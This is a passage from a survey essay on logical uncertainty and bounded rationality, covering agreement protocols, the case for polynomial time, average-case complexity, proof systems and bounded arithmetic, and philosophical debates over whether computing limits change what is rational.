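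But each message could take billions of years to calculate. Aaronson therefore asked whether agents with limited computing power could imitate the conversation so well that a referee with unlimited power, who saw all their information and every message, could hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians. Some messages required an agent to say whether her estimate was above or below a threshold, but sampling can't reliably determine this when the exact value is extremely close to the threshold. Aaronson solved this by having even the perfect Bayesians add random noise to their messages, which hides small errors.

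The number of steps in the imitation doesn't grow with the agents' knowledge, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson calls the procedure "still not practical".

Aaronson assumes that each agent can sample the possible states of the world given everything she knows, and can do the same from the other's point of view. He argues that without this ability it is hard to see how the agents could form estimates even before talking. That seems fair, but sampling given what one knows is intractable for general networks. He has shown that conversation needn't add much difficulty as the agents' knowledge grows, provided that each can already approximate Bayesian inference alone.

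Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin privately and estimate the probability that the results match. Both estimate 1/2, so they agree immediately and learn nothing by announcing their estimates. If either revealed their result, the other would know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions that Aaronson's result leaves open: when agents can reach agreement with computational efficiency, and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

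The economist Robin Hanson had earlier connected such disagreements with logical uncertainty. He studied "Bayesian wannabes", who can't do all of a Bayesian's calculations but can make sense of what the results would be. He showed that, under certain assumptions, if two of them agree to disagree about the world, they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, which could be a purely mathematical question. An argument about the economy, for example, may persist because the two sides disagree about a calculation.

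### Without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior, because an AI system and the person it works for may not share one. His agents first exchange messages until their remaining beliefs are compatible with some common prior, and then continue as Aaronson's do. Two agents with unlimited computing power and a single task need at most about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages for the whole procedure, where D is the number of possible states. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, D is about 10³⁰. If the agents have limited computing power, the procedure's running time grows exponentially with D.

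These are upper bounds on what one procedure needs, and they can be very loose. For an example with a common prior, ε = δ = 1/2 and only one possible state, Nayebi calculates a number of steps with about 26 billion digits, even though the agents have nothing to disagree about. His lower bound, which covers every procedure, is only on the order of log(1/ε) bits for two agents and one task, though it grows with the number of agents and tasks. He expects agreement to be much easier when the agents can sample efficiently from their updated beliefs, as they can in a network with small treewidth, but he leaves open which real problems allow this.

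*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), by Natalie Collina and her colleagues, drops Bayesian belief instead of approximating it. The agents don't need priors. Each agent's predictions only have to be calibrated over a long series of conversations, including on the occasions when the other agent has just made a particular prediction. Algorithms can meet this condition in polynomial time.

Calibration is enough because every persistent disagreement makes somebody more accurate. Consider the days when Alice says there is a 60 percent chance of rain. Suppose Bob then says 80 percent on half of those days and 40 percent on the other half, and it rains about as often as he says in each case. Alice's average squared error on those days is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Bob's is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20. The error falls by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between their forecasts.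 If they differ by at least ε on at least a fraction δ of all days, the error falls by at least δε² in that round. As with the corrections in Dwork and colleagues' audits, this limits the number of rounds with large disagreement, here to about 1/(δε²).

That is the same number Aaronson found for perfect Bayesians, so calibrated agents do just as well for this purpose. But the argument concerns averages over many days. Two people who argue once about whether Goldbach's conjecture is true could satisfy every calibration condition and still disagree as much at the end as they did at the start.

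Calibration also doesn't ensure that the agents agree on something useful. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best, so that a third person can act on their advice. The benefit of their agreement can shrink exponentially with the number of bits they would need to exchange to solve the problem. Earlier work gave stronger guarantees by assuming more about how the agents' information fits together, but under those assumptions a fixed number of bits is already enough to solve the problem.

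## Whether polynomial time draws the line in the right place

Aaronson's account of knowledge, Garrabrant and colleagues' traders, and Kosoy's estimators all depend on polynomial time as the limit on computation. A person cannot carry out every polynomial-time computation and can carry out some slower ones, so the choice of this limit needs a defence.

### The case for polynomial time

In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed that a problem is feasible exactly when some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. One reason to accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the choice of machine hardly affects which problems count as feasible. A laptop can go straight to any cell of its memory, while a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, has to move along a tape one square at a time. But a Turing machine can imitate the laptop in roughly the cube of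 the laptop's number of steps. A computation that takes the laptop n² steps therefore takes the Turing machine at most about n⁶, which is much slower but still polynomial.

If two methods each run in polynomial time, then applying one to the output of the other also takes polynomial time. Suppose a reasoner takes n² steps to derive a lemma that is n² symbols long, then applies a method whose running time is the square of its input's length. The second stage takes n⁴ steps. If the limit were n², each method would be feasible but using them in succession would not, which would be odd in a standard for reasoning. Cobham's axioms and later logical definitions pick out the same class without mentioning machines, so it doesn't seem to be an accident of computer design.

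Aaronson also gives a more philosophical reason for drawing the line at polynomial time. He argues that the difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on technology to matter in a theory of knowledge. The difference between finite and infinite computations is too coarse, because it ignores that finding the factors of 1591 is harder than checking them. The gap between polynomial and exponential time avoids both problems.

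But the choice of machine sometimes matters. Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. So whether factoring is feasible may depend on which computers people can build. Aaronson thinks the polynomial-time distinction is better for being sensitive to such a large change in the machine.

The limit also gives absurd results in extreme cases. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible, although it needs about 10³⁰¹ steps for an input of two symbols. The limit also rules out an algorithm that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n steps, even though it takes fewer than n² steps until the input reaches about 51 million symbols. Aaronson defends the limit by arguing that such running times rarely turn up for problems people care about, but he leaves open why.

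### An ordinary chessboard

Chess is a difficulty for this defence. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on an 8 × 8 board requires about 10⁶⁰ steps of computation, which would take 3 × 10⁴³ years at a billion steps a second. But 10⁶⁰ is a constant, and every constant is a polynomial, so Cobham's axioms give no reason why someone who knows the rules shouldn't also know how to play perfectly.

Aaronson replies that complexity theory always faces this objection. Perfect play in chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time, whether or not P = NP. Strictly speaking, this implies nothing about n = 8, since small boards could still be easy. He thinks we can still treat such theorems as explaining what we see until someone shows otherwise, because experience suggests they rarely mislead us.

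Checkers is a useful test of this reply. On an n × n board it is as hard as chess, in the sense that each game reduces to the other. Yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced, after about 10¹⁴ calculations, that perfect play from the usual starting position on an 8 × 8 board ends in a draw. Nobody knows how perfect play ends in chess. The sizes of the two games explain this difference, which the theorems about large boards can't. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and chess has more than 10⁴⁰. Aaronson's reply therefore gives us reason to presume that ordinary chess is hard, but we still have to check the numbers for the 8 × 8 board.

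### Hard questions and typical questions

P ≠ NP is a claim about the hardest questions of each length, so it could be true even if most questions are easy. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, describes five worlds we might live in, and no proof has ruled any of them out. He illustrates them with Professor Grouse, who asked the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and now wants revenge. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class afterwards.

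| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something very close to it | Nothing, because Gauss can find any answer that Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on average | Defeat Gauss only after a long search for a hard problem |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Pose hard problems that he can't solve either |
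| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Pose hard problems to which he knows the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Agree on such a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

"Easy on average" means that an algorithm quickly solves almost all the questions that any efficient process generates. Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he warned against treating this as established.

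In all of Impagliazzo's five worlds except Algorithmica, no efficient reasoner can recognise every tautology. In Heuristica, however, an efficient reasoner would rarely meet one she couldn't recognise. Doubt about typical questions is reasonable only if some questions are hard on average, as they are in Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania.

Kosoy's hidden bit uses a one-way function, so it requires Minicrypt or Cryptomania. In Pessiland, nobody can generate hard questions along with their answers. A generator turns random bits into a question, and without one-way functions Gauss can usually work back to some bits that would have produced it. He then runs the generator on those bits and reads off the answer. A reasoner in Pessiland could therefore learn to answer almost any kind of question for which she could generate solved examples. Her remaining doubts would mostly concern questions whose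 answers nobody knew, as is usually the case with mathematical conjectures.

Even Heuristica might leave more doubt than its definition suggests, because the time needed to solve a problem there may depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem, so the time to think up a problem includes all the time spent on earlier ones. The total time then triples with each problem. If the first takes a minute to think up, solving twenty in a row takes about 6,600 years.

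According to Aaronson, almost all complexity theorists believe that some NP problems are hard on average. For a few problems, typical questions are provably as hard as any. In the discrete logarithm problem, the solver is given a prime p, a base g and the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, and must find x. She can multiply the remainder by gʳ for a random r. This gives a random question whose answer is x + r, wrapped round if the sum is too large, and she can subtract r to recover x. A method that solved most random questions would therefore solve every question after a few attempts. Nobody has proved a similar result for an NP-complete problem.

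*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) presents a theorem in the other direction. If a certain, somewhat artificial NP problem is easy on uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average.

Neither worst-case nor average-case difficulty quite captures how hard the questions people face are. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), programs now solve many NP problems in practice, while cryptography, which needs problems that are hard on average, remains secure. A theory of rational belief would ideally use the difficulty of the questions that come up in life, but Aaronson points out that it is hard to say which questions those are.

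### If P equalled NP

If someone found a fast, practical algorithm for satisfiability, a computer could find any proof short enough to read, as Gödel imagined. Impagliazzo notes that it could also estimate the probability of complicated events from the evidence, because approximate counting would become easy. A reasoner whose credences were far from coherent could no longer use the NP-hardness results about Bayesian networks as an excuse. Some logical uncertainty would remain, since a true statement may have no short proof. As far as anyone knows, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi would also stay out of reach, because nobody has found a quick way to check a claimed value.

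Even if P equals NP, that might not help anyone. The fastest algorithm might take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or people might never find it. Impagliazzo sets both possibilities aside when he describes Algorithmica. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks every solution they propose. If some 1,000-bit program can find a satisfying assignment in n² steps whenever one exists, Levin's program can also find one in polynomial time, but it may take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long. In that case we have had a polynomial-time method since 1973, but it is too slow to use.

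Lingamneni assumes that P ≠ NP and, on that basis, excuses people from finding a guaranteed profit among hundreds of bets. If P equalled NP but only through an unusable algorithm, his reason for excusing them would disappear, even though the task would be no easier for anyone. Whether people should be excused seems to depend on what they can actually do, and P ≠ NP is only evidence about that.

Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion doesn't assume that P ≠ NP. If a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability exists, some of the efficient traders use it, and a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect its results. Whether P = NP affects which prices meet the criterion, but not the criterion itself. Similarly, a rule that doctors should use the best available treatment can be sound even if nobody knows for certain which treatment is best.

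Aaronson thinks unproved assumptions can still clarify an argument, because people have to say which ones they reject. Someone who holds that ordinary people should be certain of every tautology can claim that there is a fast method for recognizing tautologies, which would settle P versus NP, or that hard tautologies never come up, or that being rational requires more than anyone can do.

### Finer measures

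We could replace polynomial time with a fixed polynomial limit, such as n² steps. This would help with Aaronson's example of 432,150, because checking the last digit takes one step, while improved versions of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's test take roughly n⁶ steps for a number of n bits. However, what can be done in n² steps depends on the type of machine, and the limit doesn't allow a reasoner to use one feasible method after another. A fixed limit therefore loses the main advantages of polynomial time.

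Parameterised complexity measures a problem's difficulty by a second number as well as the length of the question. Suppose a teacher wants to appoint ten monitors from 1,000 pupils so that every pair who quarrel includes at least one monitor. The second number here is the number of monitors. Checking every group of ten would mean trying about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. A better method is to pick any quarrelling pair without a monitor, try appointing each of the two in turn, and repeat. Each appointment is a choice between two pupils, so ten appointments give at most 1,024 combinations to check.

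With n pupils and k monitors, the first method takes about nᵏ steps, and the second takes about 2ᵏ times the number of quarrelling pairs. Both are polynomial for any fixed k, but only the second remains practical as the school grows. Exact inference in Bayesian networks resembles the second method if k is the treewidth. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering's method for belief levels is more like the first, because the exponent grows with the level.

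This approach helps explain why a long question can be easy if only a few of its parts interact. But a question can have many parameters, and a theory of belief would need a rule for which ones a reasonable person should notice.

The most direct measure is the actual number of steps. With about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position, an exhaustive search for a forced mate in two examines 35³ lines of play, or about 43,000. A search for a mate in twenty examines 35³⁹, or about 10⁶⁰. It's reasonable to expect a careful player with a computer to find the first mate and to excuse her for missing the second, although both searches take constant time.

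Step counts depend on the machine, and a program can always contain the answer to a single question. We could ask instead whether any program short enough to store plays well from *every* position within a trillion steps. The limit on length rules out a giant table of answers, but complexity theorists can rarely prove that no such program exists. Cryptographers still have to estimate step counts when they choose the length of a key. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that factoring methods were improving so much that nobody could choose a length sure to be safe in twenty years.

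For a person deciding what to believe, the amount of computation a problem actually requires seems to matter more than whether the problem is in P. Polynomial time is a useful approximation to that amount because it makes general theorems possible.

### Pigeons and proof systems

Another measure of a logical truth's difficulty is the length of its shortest proof. Artemov and Kuznets use proof length in their earlier test for omniscience, and Gaifman's finite stock of sentences limits proof length indirectly. But the length of a proof depends on the rules of the proof system.

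The pigeonhole principle is that if n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, some hole contains at least two. For 1,000 holes, a formula can state that all 1,001 pigeons have a hole and no two share one. It needs about a million variables, one for each claim that a particular pigeon is in a particular hole, and about 500 million clauses. The formula can't be satisfied, so its negation is a tautology. Aaronson notes that a typical satisfiability program given this formula will try arrangements for an exponential number of steps, while a person who compares the number of pigeons with the number of holes sees immediately that none can work.

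Many such programs in effect use a rule called resolution, which combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle has exponential length. But Stephen Cook had already published a proof of polynomial length in 1976, using a system that also allows abbreviations. It works roughly as follows:

1. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole.
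2. If another pigeon was in the last hole, move it to the hole that the removed pigeon occupied.
3. Use abbreviations to describe the new arrangement. If no two pigeons shared a hole before, none do now.
4. Repeat until two pigeons remain for one hole, which is a contradiction.

Under a theory that measures difficulty by the length of resolution proofs, missing the pigeonhole principle with 1,000 holes would be excusable, but it might not be under a theory that permits abbreviations in proofs. There may be no best proof system for measuring difficulty. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) discusses the widely believed conjecture that no proof system is length-optimal, which means that for every system there is another that shortens some proofs by more than any polynomial.

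Monroe argues that counting a method as efficient only if the reasoner can prove that it is just shifts the problem of unusable algorithms to the choice of theory, because what the reasoner can prove depends on the starting theory.

### Reasoning with polynomial-time concepts

Logicians study this dependence in bounded arithmetic, a family of theories that restrict the concepts a proof may use. One of the main theories, PV₁, grew out of work that Cook published in 1975. It has a symbol for every polynomial-time function, and it restricts mathematical induction to a form that resembles binary search. Suppose a property holds for 0 and fails for some hundred-digit number. Checking the numbers one by one to find where it first fails could take about 10¹⁰⁰ tests. Repeatedly testing the midpoint takes about 330 tests to find a place where the property changes from true to false, though not necessarily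 the first.

If PV₁ proves that every x has a y with some efficiently checkable property, the proof yields a polynomial-time algorithm that finds y. So if factoring is intractable, PV₁ can't prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. Someone who reasoned only in PV₁ might know how to multiply 43 by 37 but be unable to prove this theorem, which mathematicians have known since antiquity.

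PV₁ isn't well suited to arguments about probability. In 2007 Emil Jeřábek described a stronger theory, APC₁, that is. It adds the principle that a function from a finite set to a set twice as large must miss something. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, thought this principle stronger than many arguments needed. Their theory APX₁ instead adds a function that estimates the share of inputs for which a circuit (a fixed network of logical operations) outputs 1. Its four axioms say that:

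- every estimate lies between 0 and 1;
- the estimate for a circuit that ignores its input agrees with the circuit's actual output;
- estimates of different precision roughly agree;
- the estimate for a circuit is roughly the average of the estimates with one input bit set to 0 and to 1.

For the circuit "x or y", setting x to 1 gives an estimate of about 1, and setting it to 0 gives about 1/2. The estimate for the whole circuit is therefore about 3/4.

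The estimates aren't credences, although these axioms look like the laws of coherent credence. A circuit that calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 has no input, so its value under the second axiom is 0 or 1. APX₁ is a theory for proving things about probabilities, and it doesn't determine how confident to be in a statement that nobody has proved.

*Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles* (Korten, Li and colleagues, November 2026) shows that APX₁ can't prove a simple fact about compression. Suppose one function compresses every n-bit string to n − 1 bits, and another maps the compressed strings back to n bits. At least half of the original strings won't be recovered correctly. With n = 3, for example, there are eight strings but only four compressed versions, so at least four strings are not recovered. Yet APX₁ can't prove that even one string is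 always lost when the functions are black boxes, meaning that a proof can use their outputs but not how they are computed. Whether APX₁ can prove this for functions given by explicit circuits remains open.

The difficulty is related to infinite sets. We can match the whole numbers one-to-one with the even numbers, so we can "compress" an infinite set to half of itself without losing anything. Korten and colleagues prove that, for a large class of principles about finite sets, APX₁ can prove a principle exactly when no infinite structure violates it. PV₁ can prove every principle in this class that APX₁ can. But the same paper shows that an extension of APX₁ whose estimates have small *relative* error can prove stronger pigeonhole principles, which imply the fact about compression.

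A reasoner who tests random strings finds a failure after two attempts on average. Therefore, for any two particular functions, she can be almost sure before she starts that she will find a failure within fifty attempts, even though she can't prove in APX₁ that a failure always exists.

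## Whether computing limits change what is rational or only what is excusable

Nobody should blame a person for doubting a long tautology if she had no efficient way to find out that it was one. Philosophers disagree about whether her doubt is still irrational. Some hold that rationality requires everyone to be coherent, and that her limits only excuse her failure. Others hold that rationality can't require more than an efficient procedure can achieve, so she has not failed to meet any requirement and needs no excuse.

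Smithies (2015) argues in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* that rationality requires logical omniscience, and that this is consistent with our calling ordinary people rational. On his account, the logical facts themselves justify certainty in a logical truth, whether or not anyone has reasoned their way to it. If the account extends to arithmetic, everyone already has justification for being certain whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is even or odd, though nobody can use that justification.

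In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes imagines a theorem that is extremely hard to prove. An agent called SuperMind proves it without effort and believes it, while Hughes suspends judgement. He thinks he is no less rational than SuperMind, just as someone with bad eyesight who won't guess how many fingers the optician is holding up is no less rational than someone who can see them.

### "Ought implies can"

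The usual argument for Hughes's side relies on the principle that "ought implies can": nobody ought to do what she can't do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* calls this a bridge principle because it leads from facts about an agent's limits to conclusions about what she ought to do.

1. If rationality requires her to be certain of C, then she can be certain of C.
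2. She can't be certain of C, because no efficient procedure would tell her that it is true.
3. Therefore, rationality doesn't require her to be certain of C.

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, rejects premise 1 for this kind of evaluation. He agrees that we shouldn't blame people for missing an ideal that no human could reach, but thinks we can evaluate a belief without blaming anyone for it. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, gives the example of people with somatoparaphrenia, who insist that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, even after seeing proof. They can't give up the belief, yet it is clearly irrational.

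Hughes agrees about cases like this. He says that someone whose brain forces her to favour evidence for her existing beliefs is still irrational. But he treats failing to gain a good belief differently from failing to give up a bad one. Rationality doesn't require a person to hold a belief she has no way to hold reliably. This distinction seems right, and it protects premise 1, because the reasoner has only failed to become certain. It is harder to apply to credences, which Hughes leaves for later work. Someone who moves from a credence of 1/2 to 1 gives up one attitude and gains another, so it isn't clear which part of the distinction applies to her.

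Carr also asks which inabilities should lower what we expect of people. We expect less of them because of their limited memory and slow processing, but not because of their overconfidence or unreliable shortcuts. Yet nearly everyone has limits of both kinds, and practice can reduce both. She concludes that the line between them depends on convention or context. Thorstad (2023) replies in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that the line should follow cognitive architecture, meaning the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity is one such feature, but a bad shortcut isn't, because the same mind could have used a better one.

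Complexity theory makes part of this dispute unnecessary, because no known method can feasibly compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, whichever human limits we hold fixed. But Carr's question matters for the 87,653rd digit. Hardly anyone could work it out in their head, but a laptop can, so whether a person "can" find it depends on whether we count what they could do with a laptop.

### What she can say and what she can find

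Premise 2 is ambiguous. In one sense, the reasoner can say "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is even", bet her savings on it, and perhaps make herself feel certain. If the digit is even, she then has the credence that coherence requires. In the same sense, anyone can open a safe with a 40-bit combination, because anyone can enter the combination that happens to be right.

We usually mean more than this by "can". Hughes cites the philosopher David Lewis, who said that he could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it, but that nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter. When judging rationality, Hughes holds the person's actual training and tools fixed and asks whether she has a reliable way of getting the answer right in situations much like her own.

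This test is hard to apply to mathematics. If the digit is even, a person who always answers "even" to this one question is right in every possible situation. Hughes notes that for necessary truths we therefore have to describe ways of forming beliefs fairly broadly. Described as "guessing the parity of a remote digit", her method is right about half the time, so it is unreliable. Aaronson needed families of questions to explain what a person knows, and we also need them to explain what she can find out.

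With this stronger meaning of "can", premise 2 is true of the remote digit. But premise 1 now means that rationality requires certainty only where a person has a reliable and efficient way to reach it. A defender of the ideal can reject this premise and still accept that nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder. Carr, for instance, thinks the "ought" of ideal rationality may imply little more than that the ideal is metaphysically possible.

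The argument also has to be applied case by case. It seems better to keep a principle for the cases a person can handle, such as obvious tautologies, than to drop it, as Lingamneni would, because no polynomial-time algorithm can follow it in every case.

### Appraising a belief and forming one

Coherence might be a good standard for appraising credences and still be a bad rule for forming them. Similarly, an exam's answer key can mark an answer wrong even if no student could have worked out the right one, but instructions for taking the exam are useless if nobody can follow them.

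The philosopher Christopher Cherniak was one of the first to use complexity theory against coherence as a rule for forming beliefs, in "Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic" (1984). He argued that a reasoning method that never made a mistake or missed a consequence would probably be too slow to use, so quick methods that sometimes go wrong can be reasonable. In his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. It couldn't finish testing 138 independent beliefs for consistency in twenty billion years.

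Cherniak required only that a rational agent make *some* of the useful inferences available to her and remove some of her inconsistencies. Different kinds of creature find different inferences easy, so no particular inference is required of every rational creature. Simon Evnine disagrees in *The Universality of Logic*, arguing that any rational creature must have certain logical abilities, whatever else it finds hard. The disagreement matters for Hughes's imaginary friend Morris, who believes "p and q" but can't infer p. Hughes says that Morris is rational to suspend judgement on p. But if the ability Morris lacks is one that every rational creature must have, Morris isn't a rational creature.

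Cherniak's requirement that an agent draw "some" useful conclusions is too weak to settle many cases. An agent who draws a few each day meets it, even if she doesn't notice that her laptop could compute the digit she is betting on.

Thorstad describes two ways to connect the appraisal of methods with the appraisal of beliefs. If a belief is as rational as the inquiry that produced it, a credence of 1/2 in the parity of the remote digit is rational. If we appraise the two separately, we can say that the credence is irrational but came from fully rational inquiry, and that the reasoner could have avoided it only by using a wasteful method, though for the remote digit even a wasteful method wouldn't have helped.

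Limits can also make the rules stricter. Carr discusses a fictional mathematician who infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares (23 = 9 + 9 + 4 + 1, for example), directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The inference is valid, so an ideal reasoner may make it, but most of us would call it a lucky guess. We would say the same of a person who suddenly feels certain that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is even and happens to be right. It would be strange to say that she has met the requirement while the person with credence 1/2 needs an excuse.

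Even Christensen, who defends the ideals, thinks they can conflict. Suppose someone calculates the parity of a digit, gets "even", and knows that one in five of her calculations of this kind goes wrong. A credence of 0.8 looks like the right response to her evidence, but coherence requires 1 or 0. The problem remains even if she is a perfect calculator, because she may not know that she is. Schwarz replies that only non-ideal agents face this problem, because an ideal agent doesn't base her certainty about logic on reasoning and so has no reasoning to doubt. This reply may save the ideal from contradiction, but it makes the ideal less useful to agents who do have to reason, and for them a credence of 0.8 looks more than excusable.

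Recent work is mostly about norms for limited agents. Carr thinks only ideal norms are free of convention and so fundamental. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) replies that we must check whether results about idealised agents still hold in other settings, and that we need non-ideal theories to understand what is fundamental about these norms. Tomat's *Bounded Epistemic Rationality and Norms of Inquiry* (2025) calls for philosophers to work with psychologists on norms that people could actually use. Tomat's *The Goals of Bounded Epistemic Rationality* (2025) limits rational inquiry to questions relevant to the agent. On that view, nobody has reason to work out a digit of pi until something, such as a bet, depends on it.

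### Choosing a credence to suit the decision

A weaker standard may permit too much, a worry the philosopher David Kinney raised while discussing his post *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*. The post concerns the view that protecting the far future should be a high moral priority. Kinney assumes that a maxim can guide action only if we can efficiently work out what it recommends in each case. Longtermists tell us to pay to prevent a bad enough catastrophe if it has any chance of happening. But deciding whether a Bayesian network gives an event a probability above zero is NP-hard, so he concludes that their advice may not guide us.

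A reader objected that nobody makes forecasts using networks too complicated to calculate with. Kinney's use of "ought implies can" is also open to question. He says we have no reason to take costly steps against a harm that won't happen, since we can't make it any less likely. But people sensibly buy fire insurance for houses that never burn down, because what they ought to do depends on what they could tell beforehand.

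When someone in the discussion suggested logical induction, Kinney worried about using its credences to decide what to do. If only efficiently detectable inconsistencies count against an agent, she seems free to give a catastrophe either a positive probability or zero. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion. At a credence of one in a million, the precaution is worth $10 million, so she should pay for it. At one in a hundred million, it is worth $100,000, so she shouldn't. If no efficient test can rule out either number, she can choose the one that supports what she already wanted to do. Kinney thought that always choosing a positive number wouldn't help, because the agent would then spend more and more on less and less likely disasters.

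Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion allows more freedom than this, since it permits any prices on a finite number of days. Their best reply is that choosing credences to suit one's wishes is a policy, which tests over many questions can expose. Suppose someone can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if a certain remote digit of pi is even. She doesn't feel like betting, so she adopts a credence of 0.3 and declines. If she does this for 1,000 digits and about half are even, she misses a profit of about $100, and a simple test would show that her credences were too low.

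With a single ticket, the same policy does no detectable harm, because one low credence hardly changes an average over many questions. Errors about catastrophes are even harder to detect. An event with a probability of one in a million happens about once in a million comparable cases, so no realistic record would be long enough to distinguish that credence from one a hundred times smaller. A bettor could profit from someone who gave an event probability 0 and later raised it, but only by a finite amount, which the criterion allows. Kinney's worry therefore seems right about rare, one-off decisions, though the policy reply limits it for common kinds of decision.

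### The verdicts on one ticket

We can compare the views by asking whether someone should buy a single 40-cent ticket of this kind. The last column of the table replaces the remote digit with one her laptop could find.

| View | The 10¹⁰⁰th digit | The 87,653rd digit, with a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal reasoner comes first | Buy exactly if the digit is even; missing this is excusable | The same standard, with a weaker excuse |
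| Hacking and Garber | Any credence is allowed; buy if it is above 0.4 | The same, until she learns the digit |
| Aaronson | She doesn't know the answer; no verdict on buying | She knows how to find it; no verdict on buying |
| Halpern and colleagues | She lacks explicit knowledge unless her algorithm says "Yes"; no verdict on buying | The same |
| Halpern and Pass | Buy if her credence is above 0.4 | At credence 1/2, calculate first if that costs under 20 cents |
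| Russell and Subramanian | Do what the best program for her range of bets does | The same |
| Logical induction | Any price today; near 50 cents over many digits that efficient traders can't predict | Any price today; near the truth over many digits that they can calculate |
| Efficient tests | Credence near 1/2 for a random remote position, if no fast program predicts it | Credence near 0 or 1 for random digits that a fast program can find |

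The 20-cent figure depends on her starting with a credence of 1/2. If she buys without calculating, she gains 10 cents on average. If she calculates first, she buys only when the digit is even and gains 60 cents half the time, or 30 cents on average.

Advocates of the ideal can also tell the bettor to buy the ticket on the remote digit. In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But given that it's 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because the second holds more of her circumstances fixed. Similarly, advocates can say that the bettor ought to be certain of the digit's parity but that, given that she can't calculate it, she ought to have a credence of 1/2 and buy.

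The best choice for a limited agent can be one that an ideal reasoner would never make. Suppose she can choose between a free ticket on "even", a free ticket on "odd", and 60 cents in cash. An ideal reasoner would always take the winning ticket. An agent with credence 1/2 in each outcome should take the cash, because a $1 ticket is worth only 50 cents to her. A theory for limited agents has to recommend the cash, and that recommendation doesn't follow from the ideal standard plus an excuse for failing to meet it.

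### Facts and the word "rational"

Some of these disagreements depend on facts. If someone found a fast way to predict remote digits, traders could exploit a price of 50 cents, and Halpern and Pass's agent would probably calculate before buying. The ideal credence would stay the same, but people would lose their excuse for not holding it. Some of the disagreements also depend on what human minds can do and how well a shortcut works over many bets.

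Smithies and Hughes could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether a buyer with credence 1/2 is rational. Part of that disagreement is about what "rational" means. In *Real and Ideal Rationality*, Siscoe considers the proposal that its meaning shifts with context, as the meaning of "tall" does when we turn from children to basketball players. If it does, the buyer can be rational by ordinary standards but not by ideal ones, and both philosophers can be right about her.

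Thorstad leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes our limits into account. On that view, the dispute is more than verbal. The disagreement between Carr and the 2026 reply to her is also substantive, because it is about which norms explain the others. MacFie's two mathematicians differed over which set of questions a single bet belongs to, and neither the facts nor a definition of "rational" would settle that choice.
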